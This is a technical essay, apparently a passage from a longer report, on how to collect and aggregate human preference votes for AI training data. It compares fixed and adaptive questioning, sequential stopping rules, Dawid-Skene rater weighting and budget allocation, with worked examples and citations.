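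The search can undo mistakes. At each step it compares the new response with the two ends of the current interval. If the response seems to lie outside, the search goes back to the previous, wider interval. Otherwise it compares the response with the middle of the interval and moves into one half. Correct moves are more common than wrong ones, so the search tends to move towards the right position. Once there, it repeats comparisons to confirm the position, and a late error cancels only one confirmation.

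The assumption about accuracy is doubtful for a scale with 1,000 positions, because the new response would nearly tie with the references closest to it, and raters' accuracy on those comparisons would be close to 50%. An adaptive search asks for these comparisons in its last questions. With a realistic budget, neither design could find the response's exact position.

A team would probably use a coarser scale, which reduces the advantage of adapting. With ten positions and one lie, fixed comparisons need 27 questions and repeated halving needs at most nine. Adapting then reduces the number of questions by a factor of three, compared with a factor of 143 (from 2,997 to 21) on the finer scale.

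The average number of questions also depends on how responses are spread over the scale. In *The entropy of lies*, Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018) consider a questioner who knows in advance how likely each position is. The entropy of that distribution measures how unpredictable the position is. When no answers are lies, the best strategy takes, on average, between the entropy and the entropy plus one questions. If half of all responses are spread evenly over 16 of the 1,000 positions and the rest evenly over the others, the entropy is about 8, compared with almost 10 when every position is equally likely.

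Asking questions in two or three rounds gives much of the saving without full adaptivity. On the 1,000-position scale, a first round could ask about each of 31 evenly spaced references three times, narrowing the search to at most 32 positions. A second round could do the same with the references inside that stretch. The two rounds take at most 186 answers instead of 2,997. Three rounds with nine references each, again three times each, take 81.

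### Ranking several responses

Ranking raises the same difficulty. Experimental psychologists have long used a fixed design for it, the method of paired comparisons. A person compares every pair of items, and the researcher ranks the items by their number of wins (Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues, 2009, *Sorting and selection with imprecise comparisons*). Ranking sixteen responses to one prompt this way takes 120 comparisons.

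A fixed design that has to guarantee the order must compare every pair of responses, even when raters never make mistakes. Braverman, Mao and Peres (2019) explain why in *Sorted Top-k in Rounds*. A missing pair might be the best two responses. Both would beat all the others, so no other comparison would show which of the two was first.

Merge sort, a standard adaptive method, sorts small groups of responses, then merges them by repeatedly comparing the best remaining response from each. For 16 responses it needs at most 8 + 12 + 14 + 15 = 49 error-free comparisons. No method can guarantee fewer than 45, because there are more than 2^44 possible orders.

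If one answer may be a lie, a fixed design must include every pair three times, which takes 360 answers. Merge sort can repeat each comparison until one response has won twice, so it needs at most 99 answers.

The gap is even larger when the team wants only the best response. The fixed design still needs 360 answers, since the best two may again be the pair whose order is in doubt. According to *Lower bounds for finding the maximum and minimum elements with k lies*, an adaptive knockout can always find the best of n responses, despite up to k lies, with (k + 1)n − 1 comparisons, or 31 for 16 responses and one lie. No adaptive method can guarantee fewer.

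The number of comparisons needed for sorting also rises fairly slowly with the number of lies. Trevisan (2023), in *Sorting and Selection in Rounds with Adversarial Comparisons*, credits Bagchi and Long with methods that use a number of comparisons proportional to n log n + kn, which matches the known lower bound.

### Ranking with random errors

The simplest way to sort with random errors is to repeat every comparison often enough to be nearly sure of its result. Sorting n responses this way takes roughly n log n comparisons, each needing a number of votes proportional to log(n/δ). Feige and colleagues avoid most of this repetition by inserting the responses one at a time with their backtracking search. Their method needs a total number of votes proportional to n log(n/δ), and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For a fixed δ, random errors therefore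 multiply the number of votes needed by a constant that depends on the raters' accuracy but does not grow with the number of responses.

Finding the best response takes fewer comparisons, a number proportional to n log(1/δ). One of their methods is a knockout tournament with one comparison per match in the first round, then three, five and seven in later rounds. For 16 responses this takes 37 comparisons. If every comparison favours the better response 80% of the time, the best response wins the tournament about 65% of the time. Using three comparisons in every match would take 45 in total and succeed slightly less often, about 64% of the time. Shortening the early matches saves many comparisons because the early rounds have the most matches, while the best response risks elimination in only one match per round.

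These results also assume a minimum accuracy on every pair, which near ties violate. Trevisan studies a harsher model in which any answer may be wrong when the difference in quality is below some threshold. In this model, a fixed design that compares every pair ensures that wrongly ordered items are at most two thresholds apart, and no method can guarantee a smaller limit. Trevisan's adaptive method usually achieves a limit of four thresholds with a number of comparisons proportional to n (log n)², so the fixed design's extra comparisons do add some precision.

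### When active ranking beats counting wins

Many teams would accept a design that usually gives the right ranking but doesn't guarantee it. They could then have raters compare random pairs, and rank the responses by their wins. A response's results against various other responses give some information about pairs that nobody compared, so raters no longer need to compare every pair.

Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, worked out when an adaptive method outperforms this one. They define a response's score as the probability that it beats another response chosen at random. To find the top k responses, their method repeatedly compares each undecided response with a random opponent and calculates a margin of error for its score. Once a response is clearly inside or outside the top k, the method stops estimating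 its score.

To find the top k of n responses, counting wins over random pairs needs about n log n / d² comparisons, where d is the gap between the scores ranked k and k + 1. This method measures every response as precisely as the closest decision requires, although the other decisions need less precision. The adaptive method needs about the sum of 1/dᵢ² comparisons over all the responses, times a logarithmic factor, where dᵢ is the distance from response i's score to the nearest score on the other side of the boundary between ranks k and k + 1.

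Suppose 16 responses have evenly spaced scores and the team wants the top four. In units of 1/d², the sum is about 3, compared with 16 for random pairs. That suggests roughly a fivefold saving, although the omitted constants and logarithms could change the figure considerably at this size. For larger sets, the saving can grow to a factor of about n. There is no saving if the top k responses share one score and the rest share another, because every response is then equally hard to classify. Heckel and colleagues also examined scores from two online surveys, one on environmental proposals for New York City and the other on education, and concluded that adaptive ranking would need significantly fewer answers there.

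A complete ranking must separate every response from its neighbours, so when scores are evenly spaced, all the decisions are equally hard and the formulas show no such saving. Adaptive selection helps when some neighbours are much closer in score than others.

Sorting is a better adaptive choice than this method when raters almost never make mistakes, because it needs only about n log n comparisons to find the best response, while this method needs about n² log n. In simulations with ten responses, Heckel and colleagues' method did at least as well as two methods designed for more structured data, except when some comparisons were nearly certain. The other two became much less reliable when the team replaced some of the Bradley-Terry probabilities with random ones. The team also proved that when no comparison is close to certain, knowing that the Bradley-Terry model holds can reduce the number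 of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor.

### How much a few rounds achieve

For sorting, adding a second round greatly reduces the number of comparisons. In the first round, one method picks a few responses at random as pivots and compares them with all the others. This divides the other responses into groups, and the second round compares every pair within each group. With three pivots and 16 responses, the first round takes 42 error-free comparisons and the second takes about 31 on average. The total of about 73 is closer to merge sort's 49 than to the fixed design's 120.

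Braverman and colleagues extend this to random errors. If each comparison is right two thirds of the time, the number of comparisons needed to sort n responses is proportional to n² log n in one round and n^1.5 log n in two. Finding the top k without ordering them takes a number proportional to n² in one round and n^(4/3) in two.

*Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) shows that five rounds are enough to find the top k responses in any set of realistic size using the fewest comparisons possible in the worst case, up to a constant factor. Each round estimates the scores of the remaining responses and drops those with the lowest estimates. Each round also cuts the list more sharply than the last, because a shorter list leaves more comparisons for each response.

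With r rounds, the number of comparisons is proportional to n/d² times the sum of two terms. The first depends on k and the acceptable chance of failure. The second is found by starting with n and taking the logarithm r times in succession, with a minimum of 1. For 16 responses and base-2 logarithms, the second term is 4 with one round, 2 with two, and 1 with three or more.

In *PAC Top-k Identification under SST in Limited Rounds*, Agarwal, Khanna and Patil (2022) found that three rounds were nearly optimal for an approximate version of the problem with a weaker assumption about accuracy. So the practical case for asking one question at a time is weak even when there are many responses to rank, because a team can get most of the saving by sending out a few large batches.

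### How the number of responses changes the comparison

In these examples, the advantage of adaptive questioning depends more on the question format than on raters' mistakes. With truthful answers, placing a response on the 1,000-position scale takes 999 fixed comparisons or ten adaptive ones, a ratio of about 100. Allowing one lie raises the ratio to about 143 with repeated halving. With general questions, fixed and adaptive questioning need almost the same number of questions, whether or not a lie is allowed.

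For a ranking, the advantage depends on how many responses each prompt has. The adaptive figures below come from merge sort. When a lie is possible, the procedure repeats each comparison until one response has won twice.

| Responses to one prompt | Fixed, no lies | Adaptive, no lies | Fixed, one lie | Adaptive, one lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 18 | 11 |
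| 8 | 28 | 17 | 84 | 35 |
| 16 | 120 | 49 | 360 | 99 |

When a prompt has two responses, there is only one pair to compare, so choosing a better question cannot reduce the number of answers needed. Both the adaptive and fixed designs may need three answers to guard against one lie, but the adaptive design can stop after two if they agree. The number of answers is therefore the only thing it can adapt within that prompt.

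## Deciding how many votes one comparison needs

Suppose one of two responses is better, and each rater picks it 70% of the time, independently of the others. Under a fixed design, the team collects a set number of votes and takes the majority. A single vote is wrong 30% of the time, a majority of three votes 21.6%, a majority of five 16.3%, and a majority of nineteen about 3.3%.

Going from three votes to four does not help. Four votes tie in about 26% of comparisons, and if the team breaks ties with a coin toss, the error rate stays at 21.6%. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which have three to five raters per comparison. At 70% accuracy, majority votes among that many raters would be wrong in 16% to 22% of comparisons.

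Always collecting nineteen votes and taking the majority wastes many of them, because the verdict is settled once one response has ten. A team that stops at that point reaches the same verdicts with an average of 14.2 votes. Other comparisons get too few votes. About 7% of all comparisons end 10–9, and these produce two thirds of the wrong verdicts.

### Stopping at a set lead

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test that can stop after any observation. After each one, the tester calculates the ratio of the probabilities of the observations so far under two hypotheses, and stops when that ratio reaches a chosen limit.

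Suppose response A has a votes and response B has b. If A is better, the probability of that sequence of votes is 0.7^a × 0.3^b. If B is better, it is 0.3^a × 0.7^b. Dividing the first by the second gives

(0.7/0.3)^(a − b)

The odds depend only on the lead, a − b, and each extra vote of lead multiplies them by 7/3. Wald's test therefore stops when one response leads by m votes.

To find the error rate, take any sequence of votes that ends with A ahead by m, and reverse every vote. The new sequence ends with B ahead by m. If A is better, the first sequence is (7/3)^m times as probable as the second. Right verdicts are therefore (7/3)^m times as common as wrong ones, and the error rate is

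1 / (1 + (7/3)^m)

For a lead of four this is 1/30.6, or about 3.3%.

The average number of votes is the average final lead divided by the average change in the lead per vote. Each vote moves the lead towards the better response by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. The final lead is four in the right direction 96.7% of the time and four in the wrong direction 3.3% of the time, so it averages about 3.74. Dividing by 0.4 gives about 9.3 votes, roughly half of the nineteen that a fixed majority needs.

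| Lead required | Error | Average votes | Fixed majority with a similar error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5% | 3.4 | 5 votes (16.3%) |
| 3 | 7.3% | 6.4 | 11 votes (7.8%) |
| 4 | 3.3% | 9.3 | 19 votes (3.3%) |
| 5 | 1.4% | 12.1 | 27 votes (1.4%) |

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. So if the assumptions hold, no other stopping rule can average fewer than 9.3 votes here without raising an error rate.

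The same formula applies to votes a team has already collected. A 3–2 split is a lead of one, so it is no stronger evidence than a single vote. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings per comparison and kept the three that agreed most. With plain A-or-B votes, this would make a 3–2 split, where the majority is right 70% of the time, look like a 3–0 vote, where it is normally right 93% of the time. The effect on the real data is probably smaller, because raters also marked how strongly they preferred a response, and the team dropped comparisons on which the three remaining ratings still differed widely.

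The lead to require depends on the cost of a wrong verdict. Li, Chen and colleagues (2017) minimise the probability of a wrong verdict plus a charge for each vote in *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing*. If raters are right 70% of the time, a lead of four votes is better than three or five when a wrong verdict costs as much as 73 to 152 votes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of one annotated pair between $0.10 and $0.70. At the midpoint of 40 cents a vote, a lead of four would suit wrong verdicts that cost about $29 to $61 each.

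Li and colleagues also let raters differ in accuracy. The likelihood ratio then weights each vote by its rater's accuracy. One vote from a rater who is right 90% of the time counts as much as 2.6 votes from raters who are right 70% of the time.

### The spread around the average

The number of votes varies a great deal between comparisons. With a required lead of four, a quarter finish after four unanimous votes and 61% finish within eight, but about 7% need twenty or more. The standard deviation is about six votes.

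Late verdicts are as reliable as early ones because every comparison ends with the same lead. A 14–10 result has the same 3.3% chance of being wrong as a 4–0 result.

A team may still want a cap. The Skywork project had fewer than twenty annotators, so a comparison that needed a twentieth vote would have had nobody new to ask. If the team takes the majority when it reaches the cap, the results are:

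| Cap on votes | Error | Average votes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8.1% | 7.7 |
| 19 | 4.5% | 8.9 |
| 29 | 3.5% | 9.3 |
| None | 3.3% | 9.3 |

Capping the votes at about three times the average does little harm. A cap of 11 is a poor choice, since lowering the required lead to three instead gives fewer errors with fewer votes. With a cap of 19, stopping early can save votes, but no rule can have a lower error rate than a fixed majority of 19, because that majority already uses every vote the cap allows.

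Li and colleagues prove that when the number of votes is capped, the best stopping rule requires a lead that stays the same or shrinks as the cap approaches. For example, if the cap is nineteen votes and one response leads by two after eighteen, the last vote cannot reverse the verdict, so there is no reason to collect it.

### When the assumed accuracy is wrong

The required lead depends on how accurate the team thinks its raters are. Suppose the team believes they are right 90% of the time and wants an error rate below 5%. By the formula, it should stop at a lead of two, with an expected error rate of 1.2%. If the raters are actually right 70% of the time, the error rate is 15.5%, about thirteen times what the team expects.

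Underestimating the raters' accuracy does much less harm than overestimating it. A team that requires a lead of four votes from raters who are right 90% of the time buys about five votes per comparison on average, when 2.4 would have been enough.

With a fixed design, the same mistaken belief would have led the team to buy three votes per comparison and get 21.6% of the verdicts wrong. The sequential rule does a little better because less accurate raters disagree more often, so the team buys more votes. The team can also spot the mistake early by checking how often the first two votes agree. They agree 82% of the time if raters are right 90% of the time, but only 58% if raters are right 70% of the time.

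Accuracy also differs between comparisons, so even a correct average accuracy can mislead. In *How Many Workers to Ask?*, Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014) analysed 250,000 answers to 2,700 questions on Microsoft's internal crowdsourcing platform. They measured each question's difficulty by the gap between the shares of its two most popular answers, and found that these gaps were spread almost evenly over a wide range.

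With two possible answers, gaps spread evenly from zero to one mean accuracies spread evenly from 50% to 100%, with an average of 75%. If every comparison had that average accuracy, stopping at a lead of four would give an error of 1.2%. With the even spread, the error is about 8%, nearly all of it on the harder comparisons. A majority of a fixed nineteen votes gets about 9% wrong, so stopping at a lead still halves the number of votes, to about nine. But a team that assumed 75% accuracy for every comparison would badly overestimate the accuracy of its verdicts.

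*Adaptive Crowdsourcing Algorithms for the Bandit Survey Problem* (2013) analyses a rule that doesn't require assuming how accurate raters are. The rule stops collecting votes when the gap between the two leading answers is larger than a margin of error. The number of votes needed can grow with the inverse square of the gap. If raters are right 55% of the time, the gap is 0.1, a quarter of the gap at 70%, so the comparison may need sixteen times as many votes or slightly more.

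Few teams would want to collect that many votes on a near tie, where choosing the slightly worse response does little harm. Stopping at a lead of four limits the number, because even an exact tie then takes only sixteen votes on average. Abraham and colleagues treat a slow comparison as a sign that the question is hard. In their data, good and poor workers differed little on easy questions but considerably on hard ones, so their improved rule starts by assuming that a question is easy and gives the better workers more weight as votes accumulate without a decision.

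Some comparisons may have no right answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotations record a stable preference, some a weak one that depends on context, and some no preference at all. The margin rule would eventually produce a winner for all three kinds. A team that caps the votes per comparison could record those that reach the cap as unresolved, rather than treat a narrow majority as a preference.

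### What feedback adds in information theory

In coding theory terms, a rater is a noisy channel. The channel is memoryless if the chance of a wrong answer doesn't depend on earlier answers. Its capacity is the highest rate, in bits per answer, at which a long enough set of questions can convey information with an error probability as close to zero as the team likes. For raters who are right 70% of the time, the capacity is about 0.119 bits per answer.

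Shannon proved in *The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel* (1956) that feedback does not raise this capacity. Earlier answers affect only the choice of the next question. Once the team has chosen that question, the rater's answer depends only on the true answer, so on average it adds at most the capacity to what the team knows. On average, n answers therefore add at most n times the capacity, whether the questions are adaptive or fixed.

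This sets a minimum rating budget that adaptive questioning cannot lower. Learning 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts with almost no errors takes at least about 8,400 answers from raters who are right 70% of the time. A fixed list of questions can approach that figure if it is long enough, but only by using questions that combine many facts, which raters generally cannot answer.

The theorem does not specify how long the list must be to get close to capacity. It also assumes a memoryless channel. Shannon notes that feedback can raise the capacity of some channels with memory, so the theorem does not rule out a gain from feedback when raters tire or learn as they work.

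Burnashev (1976), in *Data Transmission over a Discrete Channel with Feedback. Random Transmission Time*, let the number of answers vary and found a large advantage. For M possibilities and a small error probability P, the best adaptive design needs an average of about

ln M / C + ln(1/P) / C₁

answers. C is the capacity, here in natural-logarithm units, and C₁ measures how strongly one answer can distinguish the two most different cases. For 70% raters, C is about 0.082 and C₁ is 0.4 × ln(7/3), or about 0.34.

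In *A Simple Converse of Burnashev's Reliability Function*, Berlin, Nakiboğlu and colleagues explain the two terms through a scheme by Yamamoto and Itoh. The first phase finds a likely candidate, and the second checks whether it is right. If the check fails, the process starts again. The check is a choice between two hypotheses, like a single comparison, and the second term is the number of questions it takes.

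That term determines how many more answers a lower error rate requires. Cutting the error to a tenth takes ln 10 / 0.34, or about 6.8 more answers on average. The margin rule achieves this rate once errors are rare, because each extra vote of lead then takes about 2.5 more votes and divides the error by 7/3. With a fixed majority, the number needed for the same reduction approaches about 26 more votes as errors become rarer. The fixed design needs twice as many votes as the margin rule at an error of 3.3%, about two and a half times as many at 0.3%, and close to four times as many at extremely low error rates.

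Most of this advantage comes from knowing when to stop. Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú (2011), in *Feedback in the non-asymptotic regime*, show that a fixed sequence of questions does almost as well as a fully adaptive one if the receiver can stop at any point. When answers are right 89% of the time and the final error rate is one in a thousand, their design reaches 90% of capacity with fewer than 200 answers on average. A fixed-length design needs at least 3,100 answers to be that efficient. The difference in the number of answers is much smaller when both designs convey the same amount of information. Two hundred answers at that rate convey 90 bits, which by their approximation a fixed-length design could convey in about 270.

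Burnashev's formula concerns only the average number of answers, so it does not limit how many the longest comparisons need. Polyanskiy and colleagues find that the advantage almost disappears if running past a strict limit counts as an error. According to *A bound on the reliability of block coding with feedback*, choosing questions adaptively can still reduce errors when the number of answers is fixed and the possibilities are few relative to that number, but a single comparison offers no other question to choose. Shannon's and Burnashev's results also assume independent errors with known probabilities, so neither covers comparisons that most raters get wrong and that the team cannot identify in advance.

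### Collecting votes in small groups

The margin rule in its pure form requires the votes on a comparison to arrive one after another. Skywork's annotators took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair, so nine votes could take less than an hour if the next rater were always ready. Under a contract with weekly deliveries, they would take nine weeks. Raters can work on other comparisons in the meantime, so the wait mainly delays the team rather than wasting labour.

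Collecting votes in groups reduces the delay. Suppose the team sends each comparison to four raters at a time and stops when one response leads by at least four votes at the end of a round. At 70% accuracy, 25% of comparisons finish in the first round, 59% within two rounds and 78% within three. Comparisons take an average of 2.6 rounds and 10.6 votes, with an error rate of about 2.7%. A fixed majority needs 21 votes to match that error rate. Collecting votes one at a time takes an average of 9.3, so grouping adds a little more than one vote. Part of that increase improves accuracy, because a few comparisons finish with a lead of six.

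Limiting the number of rounds does more harm. If the team takes the majority after five rounds and breaks ties with a coin toss, the error rises to 4.2%, with an average of 10.0 votes. With a limit of three rounds, the error is 8.0%, with an average of 8.7 votes. A fixed majority of eleven votes has an error of 7.8%, so grouping with a three-round limit saves only about two votes per comparison.

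## Dividing the budget among many comparisons

A project with thousands of comparisons has to decide how to divide its budget among them, since votes saved on one comparison can go to another. Two theoretical papers reach different conclusions about whether that division should depend on the answers, because they make different assumptions about difficulty. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, assumed that all comparisons were equally hard and concluded that adapting brings no significant gain. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, let difficulty vary and found that the gain can be arbitrarily large.

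### A crowd of unequal raters

Both papers build on a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. In its simplest form, rater j gives the right verdict with probability pⱼ on every comparison, independently of the other raters. The team knows neither the right verdicts nor the raters' accuracies, but it can use each to estimate the other. Dawid and Skene's procedure starts with an estimate of the verdicts, calculates how often each rater agrees with them, weights the votes accordingly and estimates the verdicts again, repeating until the estimates stop changing.

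Karger and colleagues also assume that the team can buy more votes on a doubtful comparison but cannot choose who casts them. This assumption suits online marketplaces, where an anonymous rater picks up a batch of work and may never return.

One measure of a crowd's quality is σ², the average of (2pⱼ − 1)² over all raters, where pⱼ is the probability that rater j answers correctly. It is 0 if everyone guesses, 0.16 if everyone is right 70% of the time, and 1 if nobody makes mistakes. Two crowds with the same average accuracy can differ in quality. If 30% of raters are perfect and the rest toss a coin, the average accuracy is 65% and σ² is 0.3. If everyone is right 65% of the time, σ² is 0.09. The mixed crowd is more useful because the team collecting the labels can work out which raters to trust.

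For m comparisons and an acceptable share ε of wrong verdicts, the team needs a number of answers of order

(m/σ²) log(1/ε)

"Of order" means the true figure is this expression times some constant, which the theorem does not specify. A fixed design can reach this order. For the least favourable crowd of a given quality, even the best adaptive design improves only the constant. Simple majority voting can need a budget of order (m/σ⁴) log(1/ε), because it gives raters who answer at random the same weight as perfect raters.

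### How the fixed design weights the votes

The design assigns comparisons to raters at random, so that each comparison gets ℓ votes and each rater judges r comparisons. The algorithm then records a vote for response A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and proceeds as follows:

1. Give every rater a starting weight close to 1, with some random variation.
2. For each comparison and each rater who judged it, add up the other raters' votes, multiplied by their weights. A large positive total means that the others favour A.
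3. For each rater, multiply each vote by the matching total from step 2 and add up the results. This sum is the rater's new weight. When calculating the weight to use on a particular comparison, leave that comparison out.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Add up all the weighted votes on each comparison. The verdict is A if the sum is positive and B if it is negative.

Leaving out a rater's own vote in step 2 keeps raters from gaining weight by agreeing with themselves. Suppose all the starting weights are exactly 1, and a rater has judged ten other comparisons on which the four other raters were unanimous. If the rater agreed with them nine times, the new weight is 9 × 4 − 1 × 4 = 32. A rater who agreed with them five times gets a weight of zero. One who mostly disagreed gets a negative weight, so the algorithm counts that rater's votes for the opposite option.

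This works only if the votes overlap enough to reveal who is reliable, which requires (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)σ⁴ > 1. Karger and colleagues found that below this threshold, repeating the steps makes the verdicts worse, so a team should take the majority vote instead. They also tested the method on 50 colour comparisons answered by 28 Mechanical Turk workers. The formula predicted a threshold of about five votes per comparison, but the weights began to help only at about eight.

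Preference datasets can fall close to this threshold. At three votes per comparison, HelpSteer3-Preference has about 19 answers per rater, so weighting requires a σ² above about 0.17. This is slightly higher than the σ² of a crowd in which every rater is correct 70% of the time.

Better verdicts sometimes improve a model only slightly. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared classifiers trained on simulated votes. Dawid-Skene weighting raised one type of classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, by 1.2 to 1.8 points compared with majority voting. With a simpler type, the difference was less than one point.

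### What adapting adds when difficulty is equal

When all comparisons are equally hard, each needs about the same amount of evidence, and the average amount each vote adds depends on the crowd. Adapting still helps, since the team can stop early on comparisons where the first votes agree, but this reduces the number of votes by only a constant factor.

Even a constant-factor saving in votes can be worthwhile. *On the efficiency of data collection for crowdsourced classification* (Manino, Tran-Thanh and Jennings) studied rules that give the next vote to the comparison whose verdict is least certain. For both fixed and adaptive designs, the chance of error falls roughly as e^(−cR), where R is the average number of votes per comparison. The paper's bounds suggest that c is at least four times as large for the adaptive rules, but the bounds are loose. In simulations, c was 1.9 times as large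 when each rater's accuracy was known and 1.3 times when it had to be estimated from the votes. At very low error rates, a fixed design would therefore need about 90% more votes in the first case and 30% more in the second.

Karger and colleagues describe one case in which adapting saves more than a constant factor. Suppose again that 30% of raters are perfect and the rest toss a coin. The team can send the same batch of 20 comparisons to one new rater after another until two of them agree on every answer. Two perfect raters always agree, so this takes fewer than seven raters on average. A coin-tosser has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching any one earlier set of answers. If the batches are long enough, the total number of answers needed is of order m/σ², without the log(1/ε) term. The saving depends on some raters being perfect, which is unlikely when people compare long AI responses.

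### When some comparisons are harder

Khetan and Oh use a generalised Dawid-Skene model in which each comparison also has its own difficulty. A rater looking at comparison i sees A as better with probability qᵢ, and otherwise sees B as better. The rater then reports that impression with probability pⱼ and the opposite with probability 1 − pⱼ. The chance of a vote for A is

qᵢpⱼ + (1 − qᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

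If qᵢ is 0.8 and pⱼ is 0.9, this is 0.74. The model defines the right verdict as whichever response most raters would see as better, so it has no comparisons where the majority is wrong.

The clarity of a comparison is λᵢ = (2qᵢ − 1)², which is 1 when every rater has the same impression and close to 0 for a near tie. Reaching an error of ε on comparison i takes a number of votes of order log(1/ε)/(λᵢσ²). If the team can match the votes to the difficulty, the total is of order

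(m/(λσ²)) log(1/ε)

where 1/λ is the average of 1/λᵢ over all the comparisons. A fixed design doesn't know which comparisons are hard, so it has to give every comparison as many votes as the hardest one needs. Its total is of order

(m/(λ_min σ²)) log(1/ε)

where λ_min is the smallest λᵢ. The fixed design therefore needs more answers by a factor of λ/λ_min. If all comparisons are equally hard, this factor is 1, which agrees with Karger and colleagues' result. It is largest when a few comparisons are very hard and the rest are easy, but it cannot exceed one divided by the share of comparisons at the hardest level. If that share is 10%, the factor is at most ten.

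Khetan and Oh's adaptive scheme settles the easy comparisons first:

1. Divide the range of difficulty into levels, with λᵢ halving from one level to the next. The team needs to know roughly how many comparisons are at each level, but not which ones.
2. Give every comparison a few votes from new raters, assigned at random.
3. Run the weighting algorithm. The sign of each comparison's final sum gives the verdict, and its size shows how clear the verdict is.
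4. Accept the verdicts whose sums exceed a threshold, and keep the other comparisons open.
5. Move to the next level, give each open comparison at least twice as many new votes as before, and repeat steps 3 and 4. In the last round, accept every verdict.

If one level contains many more comparisons than the next, the team repeats the round at that level until few enough remain. The proof assumes the team knows the average clarity of the comparisons still open, but the simulations estimated it from the votes.

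In those simulations, 30% of raters were perfect and the rest guessed. With 1,800 tasks spread evenly over clarity levels of 1, 1/4 and 1/16, the adaptive scheme needed about 7/16 as many answers as the fixed one. When three quarters of the tasks had a clarity of 1, it needed about 13/64 as many. Both figures match λ_min/λ.

The savings may not extend to small budgets, and few projects buy more than five or ten votes per comparison. A NIPS conference reviewer of *Achieving budget-optimality with adaptive schemes in crowdsourcing* noted that its graphs seemed to start at about 20 votes per task. At the low end of the graphs' range, the adaptive scheme did no better than the fixed one.

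### A worked example with 5,000 answers

Suppose a team has 1,000 comparisons and can buy 5,000 answers. Raters are right 90% of the time on 900 of the comparisons and 60% of the time on the other 100, and all errors are random. The team doesn't know which comparisons are hard.

The fixed design collects five votes on each comparison. The adaptive design collects three and, if they disagree, collects six more and takes the majority of all nine. The first three votes disagree on about 243 of the easy comparisons and 72 of the hard ones, so the second round adds about 1,890 answers, for a total of about 4,890. There is roughly a 9% chance that the total would exceed 5,000, so the team should decide in advance which comparisons would go without extra votes if that happens.

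| Design | Answers | Wrong, 900 easy | Wrong, 100 hard | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five votes each | 5,000 | 7.7 | 31.7 | 39.4 |
| Three votes, then six more if they disagree | 4,890 on average | 1.6 | 27.3 | 28.8 |
| Best fixed split if the team knows which are hard | 5,000 | 13.5 | 24.7 | 38.2 |
| Nine votes each | 9,000 | 0.8 | 26.7 | 27.5 |

The adaptive design makes about ten fewer mistakes. More than half of that improvement comes from the easy comparisons, even though they get an average of 4.6 votes instead of five. Most of them need only three votes, and the rest get six more because an early wrong vote left the result in doubt.

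Knowing in advance which comparisons are hard would help much less. With that knowledge, the team's best plan using fixed majority votes (third row) would give the hard comparisons 11 votes each and most of the others five, and would still get about 38 wrong. At this budget, the gain comes mainly from responding to the votes, which would help even if all the comparisons were equally hard.

A fixed design would have to give some comparisons seven votes and others nine to match the adaptive design's 28.8 errors. That would take about 8,300 answers in all, about 1.7 times as many as the adaptive design needs.

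Khetan and Oh's formula gives a much larger factor. If every rater reports their impression faithfully, the easy comparisons have a clarity of (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 and the hard ones 0.04. The average of 1/λᵢ is 0.9/0.64 + 0.1/0.04, or about 3.9, so λ, its reciprocal, is 0.256. Dividing λ by the hard comparisons' clarity of 0.04 gives a factor of 6.4.

The formula describes how budgets grow as the acceptable error becomes very small, but the error target here is loose. The formula also omits constants that may differ between the two designs. Tossing a coin on all 100 hard comparisons would leave about 50 wrong, so a design with 30 or 40 errors does only moderately better than guessing. One of the NIPS reviewers similarly objected that a team aiming for a low average error could give up on a few of the hardest comparisons. The bound in Khetan and Oh's paper allows for this by replacing log(1/ε)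 with log(δ/ε), where δ is the share of comparisons at the rarest difficulty level. With δ at 10%, the bound requires no answers once the team accepts 10% errors.

With a stricter target, the reduction in votes is close to what the formula predicts. A fixed design needs roughly 130 votes on every comparison, or 130,000 in total, to expect no more than one wrong verdict in 1,000. Stopping each comparison when one response leads by twelve votes takes about 19,400, a reduction by a factor of nearly seven. The close match with the formula's 6.4 is partly luck, because two effects offset each other. Stopping early uses fewer votes even when comparisons are equally hard, which increases the reduction, but a lead of twelve is far more than the easy comparisons need, which decreases it.

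### Sending comparisons to better raters

Many AI developers hire raters under contract and can see who gave each answer, so the assumption that raters are strangers does not apply. These developers can adapt who answers as well as how many votes they buy. Manino and colleagues note that earlier researchers had proved an advantage for adaptive designs when a team can call on particular raters or test them beforehand.

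Suppose a team again has 1,000 comparisons and 5,000 answers, and half of its 40 raters are right 90% of the time and the other half 60%. If five randomly chosen raters vote on each comparison and the simple majority decides, about 102 verdicts will be wrong. If the team knew each rater's accuracy and weighted the votes accordingly, about 59 would be wrong.

If the team can choose who answers, it can first give each rater a test of 25 questions with known answers, which uses 1,000 answers in total. A pass mark of 20 admits about 97% of the better raters and 3% of the weaker ones. The team then collects three votes per comparison from those who passed, and two more where the three disagree. This uses about 4,600 answers, including the test, and leaves about 11 wrong verdicts. It takes longer, because about 20 people do work that 40 could have shared.

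Karger and colleagues distinguish two uses of questions with known answers. A team can mix them into ordinary batches to measure raters who cannot return, but this does not change the order of the budget, because their lower bound already assumes that the team knows every rater's accuracy. Using the questions to decide who may take part, however, raises σ². If 30% of applicants are perfect and the rest guess, a five-question test leaves a pool in which about 93% are perfect, which cuts the number of votes needed by a factor of about three.

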